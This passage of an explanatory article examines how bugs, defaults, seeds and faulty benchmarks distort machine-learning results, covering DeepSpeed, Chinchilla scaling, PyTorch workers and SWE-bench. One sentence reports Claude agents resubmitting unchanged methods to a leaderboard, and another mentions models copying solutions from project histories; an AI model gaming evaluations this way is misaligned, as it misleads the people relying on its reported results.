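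The developer's post also describes the problem when several graphics processors share a batch. Each processor counts only its own tokens, so the processors must exchange counts to compute the correct average. About a year and a half later, Limozin's team reported this fault in OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss over each processor's own tokens and then averaged the gradients across processors. The corrected version adds up the processors' token counts first. In the 2024 post, skipping the exchange made little difference, which is consistent with the team's finding that OpenRLHF's bug did less damage than DeepSpeed's. Other developers now warn about the mistake. For example, NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates it with micro-batches of 10 and 6 tokens.

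### The corrected comparison

Limozin's team found that the faulty software had lowered the fine-tuned baseline by 5.7 points, with the DeepSpeed bug accounting for most of the loss. With both bugs fixed, OpenRLHF closed the gap with verl. The team then used verl to train two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by the usual recipe and compared their average scores on mathematics tests with those of the mixed-policy methods:

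| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

The usual recipe beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. On Qwen, even fine-tuning alone came within a point of the best mixed-policy method. If fine-tuning alone had scored 5.7 points lower, it would have trailed by almost seven points, which would have looked like strong evidence for the new methods.

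The team attributes the 22.2-point gap on Llama mainly to how the methods train a model that is initially weak at mathematics, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the bugs. A weak model seldom solves a problem by itself, so it gets little reward to learn from unless it is fine-tuned first. During reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama model started at about 60% of the possible reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% in 500 steps.

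The Llama comparison is also imperfect because the team copied HPT's score of 21.5 from the HPT paper, which used a different chat template. The template is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, because the scores for LUFFY and ReLIFT, which the team did not copy, were even lower, at 14.4 and 15.6.

The bugs were in general fine-tuning code and not in code specific to the mixed-policy methods, which is why they could lower the baselines without lowering the new methods' scores. However, the five papers did not all get their weak baselines in the same way:

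| Method | Source of the fine-tuned baseline |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | OpenRLHF, with both bugs |
| Prefix-RFT | Scores taken from LUFFY |
| ReLIFT | Llama-Factory, exact settings unpublished |
| HPT | Settings not described in detail |
| SRFT | A learning rate ten times lower than the other methods used |

The error reached Prefix-RFT through reused results. SRFT's baseline was weak because of its learning rate, so fixing DeepSpeed would not correct it. For ReLIFT and HPT, the team could only assume that the baselines came from the same faulty software.

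On three tests outside mathematics, the Qwen model trained with the usual recipe averaged 59.9, slightly above ReLIFT's 59.5 but below SRFT's 62.5. A shortened version of the recipe, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 and a higher learning rate, scored 55.6 on the mathematics tests. The team estimates that this version used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY and about two-fifths as much as ReLIFT.

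Limozin and his co-authors trained only on mathematics and tested only these two fairly small models. Their results overturn the published comparisons, but they did not test whether a mixed-policy method could further improve a model that had already been fine-tuned correctly, so mixed-policy training could still be useful as an extra stage. They list seven more mixed-policy methods whose baselines may need checking. Research on other subjects could be affected too, since anyone who fine-tuned a model with the same software and settings would have hit the same bugs.

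### Baselines that were trained correctly but tested badly

A baseline can also be too low because of how researchers tested it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the reported baseline, which was the model's score before reinforcement learning, was well below the score in Qwen's official releases or in a standardised re-evaluation. In several, even the score after reinforcement learning was lower than the properly measured baseline.

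Likely causes include an unsuitable prompt, a program that failed to find the answer in the model's output, and a limit that cut long answers short. Both models in such a comparison usually take the same test, but the error can still lower the baseline's score more. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to answer in the format the test expects, and its improvement in formatting then looks like an improvement in reasoning.

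The best-known paper of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the training program handed out rewards at random. The paper started from a score of 49.4%, while the re-evaluation gave the untrained model 64.3%. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by a chip company's research group, notes that this accounts for only part of the gain. The final column below subtracts 64.3 from each trained model's score:

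| Reward during training | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

Random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, according to the paper's figures. Measured against the higher baseline, they produced a little under half, and rewarding the format alone produced almost no gain.

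These corrected gains are right only if the trained models would get the same scores on the better test. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* pointed out that the better test might add 15 points to every score, in which case the original gains would stand. The authors agreed that retesting all the models would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained weights. They also noted that two other papers had reported scores of about 64% for the same untrained model. The commenter concluded, fairly it seems, that the criticised papers had provided too little evidence to be confident in their claims, which is weaker than showing that the claims are false.

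*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the Spurious Rewards team, doesn't mention the criticism by name but reports that the team's findings held up across several prompts. It also reports that the untrained model's score depended heavily on the prompt. Adding meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and this prompt beat every existing one the team tried, including the one from the re-evaluation.

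This result makes it hard to say what the correct baseline is, so 64.3% can't be assumed correct either. It also supports part of the criticism. If nonsense in the prompt can add 19.4 points without any training, a 21.4-point gain after training on random rewards is weak evidence that the model learned to reason. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 still reports the 21.4-point gain and attributes it to training that amplifies habits the model already had, which is compatible with this view.

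Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by generating new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its starting ability, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Leaked test problems could therefore have distorted the MATH-500 comparison even if everyone had measured the baseline properly.

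### How much do library bugs usually matter?

The DeepSpeed case attracted attention because the bug changed conclusions. To find out how often bugs in a training library matter, researchers have to start from a list of bugs, including harmless ones, and measure their effects. Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021) did this for PyTorch in *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, using a tool called ReproduceML that keeps the data and seed the same across runs.

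They collected 737 bugs from PyTorch's release notes and removed those that caused a crash or an error message, along with those that came from users' own code. That left 439 silent bugs, of which 115 seemed relevant and practical to test. For each one, they tried to build PyTorch from the source code immediately before and after the fix, so that the two versions would differ only in that bug. They managed this for 49 bugs and reported results for 18. (The paper says they excluded 39 of the 49, which would leave 10, so one of these numbers must be wrong.)

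For each of the 18 bugs, the researchers trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 about 50 times with the faulty version and 50 times with the corrected one. Only one bug produced a statistically significant difference. Its fix concerned LSTMs, a type of network designed for sequences. The image network contained no LSTMs, so the researchers treated the result as an outlier. At the usual 5% threshold, 18 tests would produce about one false alarm by chance. The researchers concluded they had no evidence that these bugs affected the trained models.

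This result is informative because the experiment could probably have revealed a difference of about 0.3 percentage points, with 50 runs of each version and a standard deviation between runs of 0.2 to 0.5 points. Three other bugs did appear to have significant effects, but cloud machines had shut down unexpectedly and lost their seeds, so the faulty and corrected versions had trained with different ones. Rivera-Landos and colleagues discarded these results because the different seeds could have caused the effects.

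The study makes it seem less likely that an ordinary silent bug in a large library would change a typical result. But it tested only one network on one dataset, and a bug has no effect on a network that never runs the faulty code. The network never ran the code with the LSTM bug, and it may not have run the code with some of the other 17 bugs either. The DeepSpeed bug could affect every update in which a user combined offloading with several micro-batches.

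## How do default settings and random seeds carry a flaw?

Training code without bugs can still lower a baseline's score if its settings are poorly chosen, and library developers choose most of those settings in advance. The researcher with the science questions set four or five hyperparameters herself and accepted dozens of defaults. Each default was a decision about her experiment, but none of them appear in her script, and she would have to read the library's documentation or source code to find them. Her paper probably won't mention them either. If the developers later change a default, as happened with stemming in a ROUGE package, anyone who reruns her unchanged script with the new version will run a different experiment.

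### Why a poor default looks like a weak method

Developers usually pick defaults that worked well for the methods and model sizes they had at the time. Suppose an old method scores 70% at the default learning rate. A new method scores 68% there but would score 72% at a third of that rate. A researcher who tests both at the default concludes that the new method is two points worse. She kept every setting the same, which looks like good practice, and nothing in the result shows that the learning rate caused the gap.

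Settings for testing a model can matter as much as settings for training it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on three sets of mathematics problems while varying the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. Accuracy changed by up to 15 percentage points. Varying top_p, which excludes the least likely words, changed it by up to 8. They recommend finding the best values for each model separately. This is fairer than using one default for all models, but a researcher who tunes her own method more carefully than the baseline will still give her method an advantage.

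### Two answers to the same question

The most expensive known example concerns how to divide a computing budget between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. The computation $C$ that training requires is roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

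where $N$ is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.27}$. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, as $C^{0.5}$. The difference is large when a developer extrapolates:

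| Increase in compute | Model size, Kaplan | Data, Kaplan | Model size and data, Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Developers had largely followed the earlier advice. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, and dividing tokens by parameters shows how little text each had per parameter compared with their own model, Chinchilla:

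| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Some developers favored model size over training text even more than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Under the 2020 exponents, a model three times the size of GPT-3 should train on about 1.5 times as much text, but Megatron-Turing NLG, a model of that size, trained on 10% less. About 300 billion tokens had in effect become a default, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute partly to other developers copying GPT-3's training setup.

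Chinchilla used the same computing budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. It beat Gopher and three of the other models in the table, all much larger, on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so the error raised the developers' costs every time someone used an oversized model.

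### The first explanation and its revision

A training program usually raises the learning rate from near zero during a warm-up period and then gradually lowers it, which researchers call decay. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of warm-up and a decay spread over 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, "unless otherwise noted". They had tested the schedule and found that it made little difference to models trained to convergence, the point where the loss stops improving. But they recommended stopping training well before convergence, which their test didn't cover.

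Hoffmann and colleagues thought this fixed schedule had helped to produce the wrong exponent. To find a model's loss after 10 billion tokens, for instance, a researcher could read it off partway through a 131-billion-token run, when the learning rate had barely begun to fall. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would have reached a lower loss, so short training runs looked worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

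Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that. They reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one choice after another, using over 900 training runs in all. Their starting point was 0.88, the exponent for model size that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell as follows:

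| Choices in the experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to those of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The counting error came from Kaplan and colleagues' reasonable decision to leave embeddings out of the model size, which made models of different depths follow a single trend. They also left out the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each token. Leaving out this layer removes 94% of the size of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but only 8% of the size of the largest. The largest model is 174 times the size of the smallest, but without the last layer it appears to be about 2,500 times the size. The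 best model size therefore seems to grow much faster than it does.

The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, which was as much text as some small models should have trained on in total. These models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets grew.

Matching the learning rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, though Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. Porian and colleagues then reached an exponent of 0.50 with a constant learning rate, so decay can't be necessary for the result. Decay does lower the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Porian and colleagues also concede that "learning rate schedule" could include the warm-up, in which case Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation was partly right.

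The last row of the table involved a default in Porian and colleagues' own experiments. In the AdamW optimizer, $\beta_2$ controls how many recent steps count towards the running measure of gradient size, about 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. They first left it at 0.95 and got poor results with small batches. Raising $\beta_2$ improved those results. If they had kept 0.95, they could easily have concluded that small batches were bad for training.

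Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked on the same puzzle independently and mostly with algebra. They used the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate models of the sizes used in 2020, leaving embedding parameters out of the count. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the published version of the formula. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using one learning rate for all five models, instead of the best for each, gave 0.58.

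Both teams reject decay as the main cause but disagree about how much the other choices mattered. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to parameter counting combined with small models, while Porian and colleagues found that warm-up and tuning also had substantial effects. They disagree partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues the unadjusted 0.88. The size of each step in the table may also depend on the order of the corrections.

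Porian and colleagues trained models of up to 900 million parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues went up to 16 billion. They note that all three problems shrink as models grow, because the last layer becomes a tiny share of the model, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training, and tuning matters less. A developer who trained a very large model would therefore not have noticed anything wrong with these settings. She inherited the error from a result, an exponent measured on models hundreds of times smaller than hers.

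The 2022 paper also contained a mistake, in one of its three methods, which gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the interval should have been about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from a published figure and also got an interval more than 40 times wider. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every repeat of the fit from the same finished answer, which it describes as a common shortcut. Its central estimate was about 0.50, so the advice to scale model and data together still holds.

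### Parallel workers with identical random numbers

Shared code can also repeat random numbers that should differ. Researchers who train image models often use augmentation, which alters each image at random, for example by cropping it, so that the model sees a slightly different version each time. To save time, PyTorch can prepare images in several parallel processes called workers. Each worker began as a copy of the main program, including the current state of the random-number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Generators in the same state produce the same numbers, so all the workers made the same random choices.

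In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa published a demonstration with 16 examples and four workers. The program produced only four different sets of random numbers, each used four times, when it should have produced 16. A second pass through the data repeated the same four sets, because PyTorch had discarded the old workers and copied new ones from a main program whose random-number generator was still in the same state. At a realistic scale of 50,000 images, eight workers and 100 passes, a researcher would expect five million different random choices and get 6,250. Giving each worker its own seed made the workers differ from one another but still repeated the same numbers on every pass, so the seed also had to change between passes.

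Pärnamaa then downloaded more than 100,000 public code repositories that used PyTorch. He kept those that defined their own dataset, used NumPy's random numbers with several workers, and were simple enough for a program to analyse. Over 95% of the repositories he kept had the problem, a figure that doesn't apply to PyTorch projects in general. He didn't report how many he kept. The problem appeared in projects from OpenAI and NVIDIA, and in PyTorch's official tutorial on custom datasets, which many users presumably copied.

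The scan counted code that contained the bug but did not measure how many results the bug had affected. Pärnamaa reported that fixing it significantly improved his own model but sometimes made almost no difference elsewhere. If a baseline and a new method use the same loading code, the flaw probably affects both about equally. It would affect the new method more if that method depended heavily on varied augmentation.

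PyTorch's documentation warned that workers could return identical random numbers and explained how to seed them. One critic therefore argued that the behavior was not a bug, because the software was working as designed, though he accepted that the design didn't match what users expected. The warning was not much protection, however, because PyTorch's own tutorial failed to follow it.

The developers later changed PyTorch to give the workers different NumPy seeds automatically, but projects that still use an old version don't have this fix. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page last updated in October 2025, also notes that some programs use separate NumPy generator objects, which need their own seeding. Creating one before the workers start could cause the same duplication.

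### Choosing a lucky seed

Changing the seed doesn't fix the duplicated augmentation, because the workers still share whatever numbers they get. Choosing a favourable seed is a separate problem that can occur even when the code is correct. If someone runs the same experiment ten times with different seeds and reports only the best score, anyone with that seed may be able to reproduce the score, but it overstates what the method usually achieves. The Claude agents that resubmitted unchanged methods to a leaderboard did much the same thing.

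The false gain from reporting only the best seed grows with how much scores vary between seeds. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 5 runs is on average $1.16\sigma$ above the mean, the best of 10 is $1.54\sigma$ above it, and the best of 20 is $1.87\sigma$ above it. Reporting the best of 10 therefore inflates the score by about 0.15 points on average if $\sigma$ is 0.1 points, and by 7.7 points if $\sigma$ is 5 points.

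Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models with 20 different seeds, changing only the random choices made while the model wrote its answers. They reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The top of that range looks too high, since no standard deviation in their main results table exceeds 9. It may describe the gap between the best and worst runs, but even a standard deviation of 5 points is large. Scores varied most on AIME'24 and AMC'23, mathematics competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, where one more correct answer adds about three points.

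A claimed gain can easily be smaller than this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) presented three models called Open-RS, made by further training a small model named R1-Distill-1.5B. It reported that Open-RS3 had scored 46.7% on AIME'24, more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models with ten seeds each. The table gives each mean and the standard deviation between seeds, with scores from the Open-RS paper for comparison:

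| Model | Score in the Open-RS paper | Retest, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | – | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 ± 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 ± 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 |

Open-RS3's gain over its starting model shrank to 1.0 point, about a fifth of the standard deviation between seeds. To judge such a gain, a researcher needs the standard error of the difference between two averages, which for $n$ seeds per model is

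$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n}}$$

With ten seeds per model, the standard error of the difference in scores is 2.1 points, so the data don't show any improvement. With one seed each, it is 6.6 points, and two equally good models would differ by 10 points or more in about one of eight comparisons. DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, gained 8.3 points in the retest, more than three times its standard error of 2.6, and Hochlehnert and colleagues accept that improvement as real.

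A lucky seed probably doesn't explain all of Open-RS3's original score, which was 3.7 standard deviations above the retest average. Even the best of 20 runs would typically reach only about 38%. Different settings or hardware may have contributed, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that moving a model to another computing cluster could change its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. PyTorch's documentation warns that the same seed may not give the same results on different platforms or versions.

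The number of runs behind the original figure is also unclear. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the Open-RS scores as averages of 32 answers per question. But 46.7% matches 14 correct answers out of 30, and the other two models' 30.0% matches 9 out of 30, which is what single runs would produce.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests, which is enough to detect a gain like DeepScaleR's but not a small one. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a 2-point gain reaches twice its standard error only with 50 seeds per model. Extra seeds also don't add problems to the test, so a model that happens to suit its 30 problems will keep that advantage no matter how many seeds are run.

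### How much variation is normal?

No single figure for seed variation applies to all language-model experiments. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024 over three seeds, with each score averaged over 32 attempts at every problem. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, averaging 32 of them should reduce the standard deviation to about 0.85, so this result agrees well with the larger figures for single runs. The paper treats differences of a point or less on that test as noise.

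Some models' scores barely vary even without such averaging. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested a language model that fills in masked words over several steps and found that its score on the 500 problems of MATH500 had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so nearly every run must have had the same score. A single seed was enough for that model on that test, and a gain of one point would have been far larger than the noise.

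Repeated runs can also help separate a real effect from chance within the same study. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared models' performance when working continuously and when taking turns, using five runs on 200 tasks. The untrained model did 1.2 points better when working continuously, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.2, so the difference could easily be chance. For one of the trained versions, the difference was 17.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1.

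These figures all come from retesting finished models. Retraining with a different seed can add more variation, because the seed also affects the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* changed only the training seed and removed randomness from the test. The variation was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their experiment to detect. Training variation was much lower in *Consensus as Privileged Context*, at 0.3 points over three runs.

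Few developers can afford to train a large language model several times to measure this. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating it from a single training run by scoring the last few saved copies of the model and measuring how much the scores vary. However, all those copies share one seed, so their scores could be close even if another seed would have produced a noticeably better or worse model.

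## Why are trusted components rarely reviewed again?

Anyone could have read the line that set the wrong constant in Microsoft's ROUGE package, but it probably went unchallenged for about eight years. The researchers who relied on it were no more careless than most, but a wrong score generally looks like a right one, and researchers get little reward for spending time checking shared code.

### No right answer to compare with

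A researcher tests a new model to find out how well it performs, so she can't check its score against a known right answer the way a programmer can check that a function has sorted a list. If the score is disappointing, she can't tell from the score alone whether the model is weak or the test is faulty.

Sometimes researchers can construct a test where they know the right answer. In brain imaging, they use software to judge whether a cluster of active points on an fMRI scan is too large to be due to chance. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, randomly divided scans of healthy people at rest into groups and compared them. Because there was no real difference between the groups, a sound method should have found a difference in only about 5% of comparisons. In the worst cases, common software found one in up to 70%. Most of the excess came from a mistaken statistical assumption,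 but the team also found a 15-year-old bug in one of the programs.

Some components go unchecked even when there is a right answer to compare against. ROUGE had a reference implementation, the original Perl program, and anyone could have compared a newer package's output with its output. Grusky reports that nobody had done this for any of the 17 packages.

### Wide use taken as proof

People who choose a popular component often assume that earlier users would have noticed a serious fault. If most of those users assumed the same, even a thousand of them would have added little to any initial checking.

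The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was checked thoroughly at the start. Some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of its problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers read each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder and expressed "high confidence" that they could be solved.

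Other organisations repeated the assurance. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the agent leaderboard that Liu audited, describes every task as validated by engineers "to be non-problematic". SWE-bench's own website still presents the 500 problems as a human-validated set "for reliable evaluation". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the screening as rigorous, though Epoch, a research organisation, uses only the 484 problems that it validated on its own computers.

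By early 2026 the best models had nearly stopped improving on the benchmark, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

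| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a model that fixes the bug correctly but gives its function another name fails. In another problem, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

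The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3, a strong model, had trouble with, and those are more likely to be faulty. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss tests that are too easy to pass, because o3 could appear to have solved those problems. Yu and colleagues had already found dozens of wrong repairs that SWE-bench's scoring counted as successes.

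Leakage also helped to hide the faults, because models that have seen the solutions in training can pass unfair tests, and the rising scores make the benchmark look sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and it correctly recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

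OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to it, citing a "clearer signal" in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

The best score on those tasks had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 tasks as broken, leaving 531 sound ones, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the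 projects' histories.

### One person pays for the check

Suppose a full check of a scoring package takes ten working days, and 500 research groups use the package. The check would probably find nothing, but it might find a serious error, so on average it saves each group a tenth of a day. This saves 50 days in total, but no group would do the check for its own sake, because it would spend ten days to save a tenth of a day. In general, a check that takes $k$ days and saves each of $N$ users $b$ days on average is worthwhile for the field when $Nb>k$, but for a single user only when $b>k$.

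The SWE-bench audits give an idea of $k$. The 2024 screening took about 5,100 separate problem readings, and the 2026 audit took at least 828 more for 138 problems. OpenAI had its own reason to pay for this, because it used the benchmark to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, but a doctoral student who needs one number for a table has neither that motive nor the budget.

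Maintainers often don't have time to review their components again. Grusky notes that most ROUGE packages are the unofficial personal projects of volunteers, and argues that volunteers shouldn't be held responsible for how researchers use their code. Papers also leave out information a checker would need. Only 20% of the ROUGE papers gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring.

An error can stay in a shared component after someone notices it, because nobody is obliged to prove that it matters, write a fix, and persuade the maintainers to accept it. The gradient-accumulation error in Hugging Face's Trainer went unfixed for about three years after its first known discovery.

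### A fix breaks comparison with older results

When OpenAI removed the faulty problems from SWE-bench in 2024, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% with the same agent software. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy problems. Anyone who compared a new score with an old one would have mistaken the change in the benchmark for progress in the model.

A maintainer who corrects a scoring rule creates work for everyone who has published scores using it. Hugging Face could correct its old mathematics scores because it ran the leaderboard itself, but the maintainer of a package that hundreds of groups have installed can't rerun their experiments. A researcher who adopts the corrected version also has to retest her baselines instead of copying their old scores.

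Leaving a known two-sided flaw alone can be reasonable if people use the scores only to compare methods. But the maintainer needs evidence that the flaw is two-sided, and users need to know it exists. OpenAI avoided the problem in 2026 by no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, which gives up the comparison with older models.

### Review looks at changes

In most software projects, a programmer proposes a change and a colleague reads the altered lines, usually with a few surrounding lines. This focuses attention on the code most likely to contain a new mistake. But once a line is accepted, nobody has to look at it again until someone edits it. Tests can be just as narrow. OpenAI partly blames the faults in SWE-Bench Pro on tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change.

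Reviewers can also miss how a change affects code they aren't shown. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some code from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, after a checking tool warned that the code used memory before any value had been stored in it. The maintainer asked about the removal on an OpenSSL mailing list and met no serious objection. But one of the deleted lines also fed nearly all the randomness into the generator that OpenSSL uses to make secret keys. Without that line, the generator's output varied mainly with the running program's identification number, which had at most 32,768 values, so an attacker could try them all.

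Code can even become wrong without being edited, so reviewers who look only at edits would miss the error. In 2014 chemists published scripts for calculating how a molecule should appear in nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for working out its structure. The scripts relied on the computer listing files in a certain order, but only some operating systems did so. In 2019 a group at the University of Hawaii reported in the journal *Organic Letters* that the scripts gave different answers for the same files on different computers.

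Conference reviewers judge what is new in a paper, which doesn't include scoring code borrowed from other work. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, encourages authors to submit their code as supplementary material but tells reviewers in its handbook that they are "not required to read it".

### Corrections and retractions

Journals in most sciences publish a correction when someone finds an error in a paper, or retract the paper if its conclusions no longer hold. Grusky looked for such notices in machine learning. Five major conferences in the survey (NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and CVPR) had no formal policy for either, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted one only in 2021. Grusky found nine retractions among 110,689 papers, or about one in 12,300, and all nine were in the ACL's archive.

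For comparison, 755 of the papers in the same survey cited a faulty ROUGE package. Most didn't deserve retraction, and a short note with corrected scores would have been enough. But the small number of retractions is not evidence that errors are rare.

The rules have since become stricter about misconduct. NeurIPS may now investigate ethical violations at any time after publication and revoke a paper's published status. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS and ICLR treat invented references as grounds for rejection or retraction. These rules fit honest errors less well. NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference, which doesn't help someone who learns years later that her scoring package was wrong. She can post a corrected version elsewhere, but people who download the original may never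 see it.

Even blatant problems can be hard to remove from the record. Destefanis and colleagues found two papers with phrases such as "novel insects" where the writers meant "new bugs", a sign that someone had used automatic translation to disguise copied text. They asked the authors, editors and publishers to retract both papers, which other researchers had already cited, but did not succeed.

### How many published experiments contain errors?

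Retractions are a poor measure of error rates, so researchers have to audit papers directly. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) examined 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They looked for arithmetically impossible results, which they could do without the original data or code.

Papers in this field usually report several measures that depend on one another. Suppose a model flags program files as faulty. Recall $R$ is the share of faulty files that it flags, precision $P$ is the share of flagged files that are faulty, and $F$ is the share of sound files that it flags by mistake. Together these fix the share of all files that are faulty:

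$$d=\frac{PF}{PF+R(1-P)}$$

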